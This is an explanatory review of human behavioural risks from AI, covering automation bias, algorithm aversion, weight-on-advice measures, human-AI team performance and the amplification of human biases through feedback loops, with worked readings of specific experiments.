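# Human behavioural risks from AI systems and the social-science methods used to study them

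## What are human behavioural risks from AI?

A human behavioural risk from AI is a risk of harm that depends on how people respond to, use or supervise a system, not only on faults in the system. For example, a doctor may accept a program's wrong reading of a scan because the program is usually right. A civil servant in a hurry may paste a chatbot's summary into a briefing, and colleagues may then cite its false figures. In both cases the software made a mistake, but the mistake did harm only after a person accepted it. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI called for social scientists to join the work on AI safety.

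A purely technical fault can cause harm regardless of how people behave. For example, a warehouse robot that misreads a sensor can drive into a shelf whether or not anyone trusts it. In deliberate misuse, someone sets out to cause harm and uses AI to do it, as when a fraudster clones a voice. Behavioural risks mostly come from people who mean well, or who would at least have hesitated to do the harm without AI's help. These categories overlap, since many behavioural risks begin with a technical fault, and letting a machine make slightly misleading claims on one's behalf is close to misuse.

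Such cases are hard to place in standard lists of AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This splits up behavioural risks, putting manipulation under malicious use and over-reliance under systemic risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database since enlarged to 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, classifies each risk by its cause. It attributes 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. Another 21% are classed as "other", which includes both risks from the interaction of people and AI and risks whose cause the original framework left vague, so the figure doesn't measure how common behavioural risks are. Slattery and colleagues also note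 that the frameworks rarely theorised the interaction between people and AI.

### A hiring example, step by step

*The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) provides the clearest worked example of human behavioural risks from AI. Government Communications, the UK government's communications service, wrote it after introducing its own AI assistant across more than 200 public bodies. In the toolkit, "hidden" risks are unintended consequences that people overlook until they grow into an obvious problem.

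Suppose a tool that scores job applications marks down a group of applicants for reasons unrelated to the work. The tool harms no one until somebody uses it. Then a company buys it to sift applications, although it could have sped up recruitment in other ways. The company makes training optional, so a manager can start using the scores without having learned to recognise a biased one.

Sarah, a hiring manager, uses an AI tool that gives each applicant a score and a short rationale. Company rules require her to check the scores before she draws up a shortlist. She looks at every one, and they all seem plausible. She also assumes that her employer is unlikely to provide an untrustworthy tool. Because she trusts the scores, she changes nothing and does not ask a second assessor to review them. Good applicants miss the chance of an interview. The damage is limited if one manager does this, but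 the bias spreads through the labour market if second assessment becomes a formality everywhere.

The links affect one another. Sarah trusts the tool because it was purchased, so a careless purchasing decision also weakens her check on it. Fixing one link would not always be enough, because a second assessor who sees the tool's score before forming an opinion may repeat Sarah's mistake.

Sarah's case involves a technical fault, since an unbiased tool would have done no harm. But Government Communications also describes Marco, whose employer automates all his easy tasks so that he can spend the whole day on difficult ones. Marco loses the rest that the easy tasks gave him, and he and his colleagues tire and get less done, even though no system produces a wrong output.

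Sarah and Marco are fictional. Government Communications wrote its scenarios as thought experiments because there were few past cases to learn from. The scenarios show how a harm could happen, but not how often it does.

### Six categories for employers, five for researchers

Government Communications sorts hidden risks into six categories, as prompts for teams that then follow five steps to manage them:

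- Quality assurance: people use inaccurate or mediocre outputs in their work.
- Task-tool mismatch: people use a tool for something it does badly.
- Perceptions, emotions and signalling: staff or the public react to what the new tool seems to mean, for instance that jobs will go.
- Workflow and organisational challenges: the tool adds work, changes routines or catches on in some teams and not in others.
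- Ethics: its use breaches legal rights or accepted norms, such as equal treatment.
- Human connection and technological overreliance: an organisation removes people from roles where they mattered, or reaches for software to solve a problem that is not technical.

These headings suit an employer introducing a tool. For research, it is more useful to group the risks by what the person is doing when each one arises, because that determines what an experiment has to measure. This gives five groups.

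People take advice from AI systems, and may accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. They delegate tasks to a system, and may let it do things they would not do themselves. They can be influenced by a chatbot's arguments or by a product that steers them towards a purchase. They change with long use, as they lose skills or form attachments. They also supervise systems, which means approving, correcting or stopping what a system does, and they may fail to do so. Sarah belongs in two of these groups, because she treats the score as advice while her employer relies on her to supervise the system.

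### Human autonomy and automation bias in official accounts

Bengio and colleagues devote a section to "risks to human autonomy". They define autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. It requires motives that are really one's own, the freedom to act, and the competence to understand and plan. Automation bias, the tendency to use an automated output in place of one's own checking, weakens that competence. Even before current AI, studies of aviation and task monitoring had found that people missed problems an automated system failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice.

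The European Union's AI Act also names automation bias as a hazard for people who oversee high-risk AI systems. The Act requires human oversight of these systems, meaning that a person can check, correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have little access to data on real use, have few long-term studies, and do not agree on how to define autonomy when people work with AI.

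### Bias, and fast and slow thinking

A cognitive bias is a systematic and predictable error in judgement. A bathroom scale is biased if it always reads two kilograms too heavy, and noisy if its readings vary randomly around the right weight. If a hundred managers at Sarah's company misjudge applicants at random, many of their errors cancel out, but if they all lean towards the same machine's score, the errors add up.

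Two biases that come up often in work on AI are anchoring, where an initial suggestion sways a person's final judgement, and confirmation bias, where people favour information that fits what they already believe.

Psychologists often explain such errors by distinguishing two modes of thought. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes System 1 as fast, intuitive and associative, and System 2 as slow, deliberate and analytical. People can accept a fluent rationale using System 1 alone, but checking it against the application requires System 2, and they tend to avoid that effort. The two systems are a simplified model of thinking, useful mainly because it predicts that people will check less when checking takes more work.

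### What three disciplines contribute

Behavioural economics observes choices with real stakes. People can say in a survey that they weigh an AI's advice carefully without facing any consequences if they don't, so economists pay participants according to what they decide. Some evidence suggests that stakes matter for automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers thirteen studies that looked for the bias, and nine found it. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the task or no knowledge of it. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks from their own field. Experts both know more and care more about these tasks, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of stakes from that of skill.

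Experimental psychologists isolate mental processes by changing one feature of a situation, such as the order in which people see the evidence and the advice, while holding the rest constant. They infer the mental process from how behaviour changes. Marketing researchers study how a product's price, default settings, wording and design affect what customers do. Chatbots and AI assistants are also products, and their makers can vary all of these features.

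### How to read an experiment

A study that Bengio and colleagues cite as evidence of automation bias clearly illustrates the basic ideas of experimental design. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value "according to the AI", and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had in fact written the values themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

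The researchers randomly assigned participants to different conditions. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one, while the other half only had to reject it. With groups this large, random assignment spreads careful and careless people about evenly between the two halves, so a difference in results can be attributed to the typing. The researchers also varied whether the first three values were all right or all wrong, and whether the best performers could earn a bonus.

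A control group goes without the thing under study so that researchers have a comparison. The people who did not have to type were the controls for the typing requirement. But everyone in the experiment worked with AI suggestions, so while we can learn from it how extra effort affected checking, we can't learn whether the suggestions made people better or worse than they would have been alone.

Beck and colleagues preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and planned approach before collecting the data. Without such a record, researchers can try many comparisons, publish the one that worked, and leave out the predictions that failed. Two predictions failed in this study, as neither the quality of the first three values nor the bonus made a meaningful difference.

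The typing requirement led people to reject fewer values and miss more errors, as the account of fast and slow thinking predicts. But they also rejected fewer correct values, so they judged 68% of values correctly, compared with 66% for the half who did not have to type. Bengio and colleagues report only the missed errors. That may be fair where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, but it leaves out the drop in false alarms.

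An increase from 66% to 68% is a rise of two percentage points, or about three per cent. Confusing the two measures can mislead badly, because a risk that goes from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 has risen by one percentage point but by 100 per cent. Bengio and colleagues write that clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided was "approximately 6% lower" after months of working with AI. If the clinicians had previously found tumours in 30 of every 100 patients, a drop of six percentage points would leave 24, and a drop of six per cent would leave about 28.

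Beck and colleagues report a p-value of 0.028 for the two-point gap in accuracy, which means that if typing had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a hundred. A 95% confidence interval is more informative. It is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies. Working back from the p-value gives an interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.8 points, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly double the estimate. The gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, sex, attitudes and time spent.

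Participants who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did, but making people more sceptical would not necessarily make them more accurate. The researchers measured these attitudes in a survey a week earlier, which fewer than half of the participants had taken. They did not assign the attitudes, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

### Testing Sarah's trust

Two experiments are directly relevant to Sarah's undue trust, and both included decisions without AI for comparison. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. The résumés indicated race through names and memberships, and the researchers had matched the work histories for quality. Participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no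 AI or when its recommendations treated the groups equally. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose its members up to 90% of the time.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a sums task or played a lending game for money. Personnel professionals earned more if one of their chosen applicants had solved more sums. Some participants decided alone. Others saw recommendations from either a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, or a "fair" model, which ignored both.

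Unlike Sarah, these professionals often went against the model. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the model would have earned most of them more. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better. Even weak influence from a model did harm. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women, while those with the generic model tended to choose against them. Participants were also no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

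The human check did not remove the bias in either experiment, though people followed the machine's recommendations closely in one and loosely in the other. Money, professional experience and an explicit warning that the generic model could lead to discrimination may all have made the European participants more independent. The résumés in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were evenly matched, which gave people little reason to depart from a recommendation. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered.

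## When do people follow wrong AI advice, and when do they reject good advice?

The résumé screeners in Wilson and colleagues' experiment mostly followed the AI's advice, while the personnel professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study often went against it. Other researchers have also found both automation bias and algorithm aversion, and the same person can show either one. Which one people show depends a lot on the task and on what they have seen the system do.

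### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, if a hospital program warns staff about dangerous drug combinations, a nurse who withholds a safe drug because of a false warning makes an error of commission, and a nurse who gives a dangerous combination because no warning appeared makes an error of omission. Most experiments on AI advice attach a suggestion to every question, so they measure errors of commission and provide little evidence about errors of omission.

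Someone who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice might have been wrong anyway. Medical researchers therefore count "negative consultations", in which a doctor first judges a case correctly, then sees wrong advice and switches to it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that put the rate at 6% to 11% across several medical fields. It also cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of others, in which wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

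### Why people abandon a better forecaster

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as parole violations better than human experts. A later analysis of 136 studies found that the formulas had an average advantage of 10%. People often still preferred the human forecaster. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) suspected that people forgive their own mistakes more easily than a machine's. For example, a driver may excuse their own choice of a slow route but stop using a navigation app that picks the same one.

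In the first of their five studies, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer. They used facts such as test scores and work experience to forecast how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. The researchers randomly assigned people to watch the model make 15 forecasts, make 15 themselves, do both, or do neither. Those who made or watched forecasts also saw the true results. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast that came close.

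People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies, so avoiding it tended to cost people money. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reported that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

Later writers often cite the 2015 paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that participants in that study who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than they chose a human. They then ran experiments in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. When they asked other researchers to predict the result of one experiment, the researchers predicted aversion.

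Differences between the studies help reconcile their findings. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. They also mostly compared it with another adviser, whereas most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants compared it with themselves. People tend to favour their own opinion over anyone's advice, so someone who rejects an algorithm may be overconfident rather than suspicious of machines. Logg and colleagues did find a weaker preference for algorithms when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing the model err also put people off it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

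Trust also depends on the task. People rely more on friends than on software for recommendations of books, films and jokes, where there is no correct answer. Castelo and colleagues (2019) argued that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, a summary of this research, also mentions a suggestion that people accept algorithms more readily when deciding for others than for themselves. The 2015 experiments fit this suggestion poorly, because participants were forecasting other people's success and still turned against the model.

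### Measuring how far people move towards advice

Logg and colleagues used a method called the judge–advisor experiment. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice, and then makes a final estimate. The researchers calculate the weight on advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the person covers:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 55, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

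In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice of 163 pounds. Some were told the figure came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the "algorithm" averaged earlier participants' guesses. The average weight on advice was 0.45 in the group told about an algorithm and 0.30 in the group told about earlier participants. The advice was identical, so only the label can explain the difference.

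We can't tell from the weight alone whether people relied on the advice sensibly. In the example above, the weight is 0.75 whatever the true answer is. If the true answer is 58, the person has reduced their error from 18 to 3, but if it is 42, they have increased it from 2 to 13.

The best weight depends on how accurate each party is. Suppose that the person and the adviser make independent errors and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The weight that minimises the average squared error is then

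best weight = person's error variance / (person's error variance + adviser's error variance)

where the variance is the average squared error. If both are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is half the person's, its variance is a quarter as large, and the best weight is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8.

The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect. Even the people who "appreciated" the algorithm used its advice too little, giving it an average weight of 0.45. An average can also hide large differences between people. If half of a group ignored the advice and half copied it, the average weight would be 0.5.

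### Shaw and Nave's unreliable chatbot

To tell good reliance on AI advice from bad, researchers need questions with known answers and advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used both in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants in total.

Each participant answered seven questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. Participants with AI could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers controlled its answers, so the results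 reflect how people behaved more than how good the model was.

In Study 1, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory, some with an AI chatbot and some without. Those without it answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with it answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they were only slightly able to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

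Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, with an average of 77.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 without AI. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. If we read the scale as the percentage of answers people thought they had right, those without AI overestimated their accuracy by about 20 points, and those with AI by about 26.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so. As with the attitudes in Beck and colleagues' experiment, these links may not be causal.

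Study 2 tested time pressure on 485 people, some of whom had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on questions without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on questions with it. But when people consulted the chatbot, those with the time limit did not follow its wrong answers more often (72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without a limit).

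Shaw and Nave conclude that a correct chatbot can protect people against time pressure. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice answered 71.3% of questions correctly when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. People who used it once or never answered 34.0% correctly overall. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

In Study 3, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers. Since the money and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which helped.

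### When is it sensible to defer?

These results might suggest that people were foolish to use the chatbot. To check, let *p* be the share of questions on which the chatbot is right. The expected accuracy in Study 1, in per cent, for people with access to it is then

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) = 31.5 + 39.5*p*

When *p* is 14.3/39.5, or about 0.36, this equals the 45.8% that people achieved alone. A chatbot that was right on more than 36% of the questions would therefore have improved the group's average. The chatbot in the study was right only about half the time, but that still gives an expected accuracy of 51%, which is higher than people achieved alone.

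The calculation assumes that people's reliance does not change with *p*. That is doubtful when *p* is far from the 50% that the researchers tested. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, people might check it less, and their accuracy on the questions it got wrong could fall below 31.5%. If it were nearly always wrong, some would notice and stop asking. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious.

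The same method can be applied to Study 3:

| Group in Shaw and Nave's studies | Accuracy without AI | With AI, when it was right | With AI, when it was wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Pay and feedback made people better at rejecting wrong answers but improved their unaided accuracy even more, so a wrong chatbot lowered their accuracy by about 19 points, compared with about 12 in the control group. To benefit, they needed a chatbot that was right more than about 53% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because each person answered just one question without AI.

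Deferring was therefore not irrational on average in Study 1. Participants received no feedback and had little reason to expect that someone had told the chatbot to mislead them. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. But participants could have done better by being more selective. They would have answered about 58% of questions correctly, instead of 51%, if they had kept their gains when the chatbot was right and matched their unaided accuracy when it was wrong.

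### Is "cognitive surrender" different from automation bias?

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour they observed "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and stops reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a limited task, such as a sum to a calculator, but stays in charge of the problem. They propose that AI now acts as a "System 3", alongside the fast and slow modes of human thought. They consider surrender a broader habit of dependence than automation bias, which they say refers to particular errors. In education research, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the distinction to explain why students might learn less from generative AI than from earlier tools.

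The experiments don't establish that people stopped reasoning. Shaw and Nave counted it as surrender whenever someone followed a wrong answer from the chatbot, which happened in 73.2% of the cases across the three studies where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. But the chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people without AI got more than half the questions wrong. Someone could have thought about the bat-and-ball problem, settled on the wrong answer of ten cents, and then found that the chatbot gave the same answer.

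We can estimate how often the chatbot's wrong advice caused wrong answers in Study 1. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and people consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the questions where it was wrong. If access to the chatbot didn't affect accuracy on the other questions, accuracy fell by 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points, on the questions where people consulted it. So for every 100 wrong answers people got from the chatbot, they followed about 80, but they would probably have got about 53 of those 80 questions wrong without it.

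A loss of 27 points is still large, and earlier researchers would call the mistakes behind it errors of commission. Whether people also stopped thinking is a separate question. To test that, researchers would need to observe how people think, for instance by recording their own answers before they see the chatbot's. For now, "cognitive surrender" is best treated as a possible explanation of automation bias with chatbots, rather than a separate effect.

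### Time pressure and experience among pathologists

Rosbach and colleagues first recorded the unaided answers of 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with estimates from a real AI model. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

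AI reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had one. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of 560 judgements (about 7%), an expert who had been right without AI ended up on the wrong side along with the model. In 29 others, the model helped an expert move to the correct side. So although average error fell, experts who switched sides to agree with the model were wrong more often than right.

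The 7% is hard to interpret. The 560 judgements include many in which the model was right, so experts were misled at a higher rate when it was wrong. But people who judge the same image twice sometimes change their minds without any advice. The study had no group that did the second round without AI, so we don't know how many of the 38 changes the model caused, or whether practice contributed to the better estimates.

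Time pressure did not make these switches more common, with 19 in each condition. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the bias became more severe. But with so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that time pressure made the experts rely more on the model in general. Their average score on a measure similar to weight on advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

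More experienced pathologists relied less on the model, which may protect them when it is wrong. But Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

### Do people mind errors on easy tasks more?

Current AI systems often succeed at tasks people find hard and fail at tasks people find easy. A mistake on an easy task might damage trust more than one on a hard task, because it would make the system look unpredictable. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 adults in the United States in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*.

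Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple to complex. The researchers randomly varied whether it failed on one, three or five of them, and whether those were the easiest or the hardest. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price drawn, not their bid. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the tool is worth to them.

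Average bids fell from 27 cents among people who had seen one error to 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 cents after errors on hard tasks, but the difference was not significant.

Errors lowered people's bids surprisingly little. If success pays 50 cents, a tool that works nine times in ten is worth about 45 cents per attempt, and one that works half the time is worth 25. The difference in value is 20 cents, but bids differed by only 6. People who saw the better tool bid far less than it appeared to be worth, while those who saw the worse one bid close to its value. Some of the caution may be reasonable, since participants had to write the instructions for the tool themselves and might have doubted that they could. Still, they did not abandon the tool after a few mistakes. The experiment offered no human alternative,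 so it can't show whether they would have forgiven a person more easily.

### Do people and AI do better together?

If people followed AI when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong, a person and an AI together would beat either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

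People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Part of this shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because the better of two imprecise scores tends to be inflated by chance.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis shows both outcomes with the same design. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for people with the AI. People alone classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, compared with 73% for the AI and 90% for people with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest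 that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

Shaw and Nave's figures imply a similar pattern. If their chatbot had been right 90% of the time, the formula above predicts that people with access to it would have been right 67% of the time, much better than the 45.8% they managed alone but far below the chatbot's 90%, partly because people often didn't consult it. By the same formula, people with the chatbot would beat both the chatbot and people alone only if it was right on 36% to 52% of questions. Once an AI is clearly better than its users, they can lose more accuracy by failing to use its good advice than by accepting its bad advice.

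The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They did somewhat better than either alone on creative work such as writing (*g* = 0.19), but there were few such studies and the gain could be due to chance.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects allowed the second comparison, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the human team checked only 30 papers at each step. The analysis also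 includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the systems in it are weaker than those people use now.

In nearly all of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the AI made a suggestion and a person made the final decision. Only three gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, whether the comparison was with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. Those experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled trials to test whether dividing the work itself improves results.

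## How do human biases and AI outputs reinforce each other?

In the experiments described so far, influence ran only from the system to the person. In ordinary use, people also affect what the system produces. Their past judgements become its training data, and the wording of their questions influences its answers. Biases can therefore build up in at least three ways. A model can learn a human bias and reproduce it in a stronger form, a slanted question can lead to a slanted answer, and a model's stated confidence can raise its user's confidence.

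### How a small bias grows

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time. Much of this bias came from the early trials and faded with practice.

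The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65.33% of 300 new sets as "more sad". When they trained the same model on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the exaggeration came from training on the human answers.

The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. Suppose people guess at random but answer "sad" 53% of the time. A model that answers "sad" on a random 53% of sets will match 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2%, of the human answers, while one that always answers "sad" will match 53%. Because training aims for the best match, it pushes the model towards always answering "sad". Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the model on random answers with a three-point bias towards "sad", and it classified every set as sad. When they added the same bias to otherwise correct answers, the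 model's bias stayed at three points. The real human answers were right 63% of the time, and the bias of the model trained on them fell between these two results.

A new group of 50 people first judged faces on their own. For each of 300 further sets of faces, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer, and could then change theirs. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in the first answers, because a drift towards "sad" in those would mean that people had absorbed the bias and were not just copying the model.

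| Who judged the faces in Glickman and Sharot's experiment | Answered "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Model trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New group, before any advice | 49.9% |
| New group with the model's advice, average | 56.3% |
| New group with the model's advice, last of six blocks | 61.4% |
| Another group, before any advice | 50.6% |
| The same group with other people's advice, average | 51.5% |

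We can use these figures to measure both halves of the loop. The model's bias was 15.33 points and the bias in its training data was 3.08 points, so it amplified the bias by a factor of about 5. The share of the model's bias that people absorbed has the same form as the weight on advice:

absorption = (56.3 − 49.9) / (65.3 − 49.9) ≈ 0.42

In the last block it was about 0.75. On average, then, a bias of 3 points in the first group became a shift of more than 6 points in the next.

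Glickman and Sharot went round the loop only once and never trained a second model on the people the first had influenced, so their results don't show that the bias doubles each time. The factor of 5 also can't stay constant. People in the last block had a bias of 11.4 points, and five times that is 57, but even a model that calls every set sad has a bias of only 50.

### Why people learned less from other people

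Advice from other people produced no reliable shift. One reason is that the human advisers were less biased than the model. They had seen the first group's answers, much as the model had, but they answered "more sad" only 54.8% of the time. Participants may also have trusted a machine more. To separate these explanations, the researchers told some people that the model's advice came from a person, and told others that human advice came from an AI. Bias grew in both groups, reaching about 55% in the last block, less than the 61.4% among people who knowingly took advice from the AI. Both the advice and its label therefore contributed.

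The label had a particularly large effect on whether people changed an answer. When the adviser disagreed with them, people who believed it was an AI switched answers about 32% of the time, whether or not it really was one. People who believed it was a person switched 17% of the time if the advice came from the AI and 11% if it came from people.

This trust was reasonable, because the model was right about 66% of the time despite its bias, slightly more often than the people who had trained it. But participants who learned from it also picked up its bias.

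Glickman and Sharot found similar effects in other tasks. When 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points shifted their own estimates by about 2 points, and by about 5 points in a follow-up with longer exposure. An accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate. People said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

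The researchers also used Stable Diffusion, a real image generator, to make pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed White men. Participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. The researchers did not test whether any of these effects lasted.

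### Keeping a model's errors after it has gone

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) examined what happens when people stop using a biased system. The task resembled a medical one, but the participants were not clinicians. The first experiment used 169 psychology students, and the other two used 199 and 197 people from an online recruitment site.

Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For some participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells, and for the rest the rule was reversed. Some also saw recommendations from a supposed AI, which were always wrong for samples with a 40/60 split of colours and right for all others. People without the AI got only about 6% of the 40/60 samples wrong.

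In the second experiment, people with the AI misclassified 35% of these samples. After the researchers withdrew it, they still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only slightly, from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. Other participants in that experiment did the task alone first, but this did not protect them. Their error rate rose from 7% to 37% when they received the AI's advice.

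Noticing that the AI made mistakes did not prevent people from repeating them after it was removed, since 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had noticed. One possible explanation is that people treated the AI's answers as information about the disease and revised the rule they had learned. This is supported by the finding that people who had worked with the AI also tended to classify new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of its error. Vicente and Matute also suggest that people may have needed time to return to careful checking after relying on the AI. They write of influence "in the long term", but the phase without AI came straight after the phase with it, so the experiments can't show how long the errors last.

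### Slanted questions and slanted answers

Confirmation bias affects how people search for information as well as how they judge it. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the rule was "even numbers going up by two". They proposed only sets that fitted this guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and so never learned that the rule was any three rising numbers.

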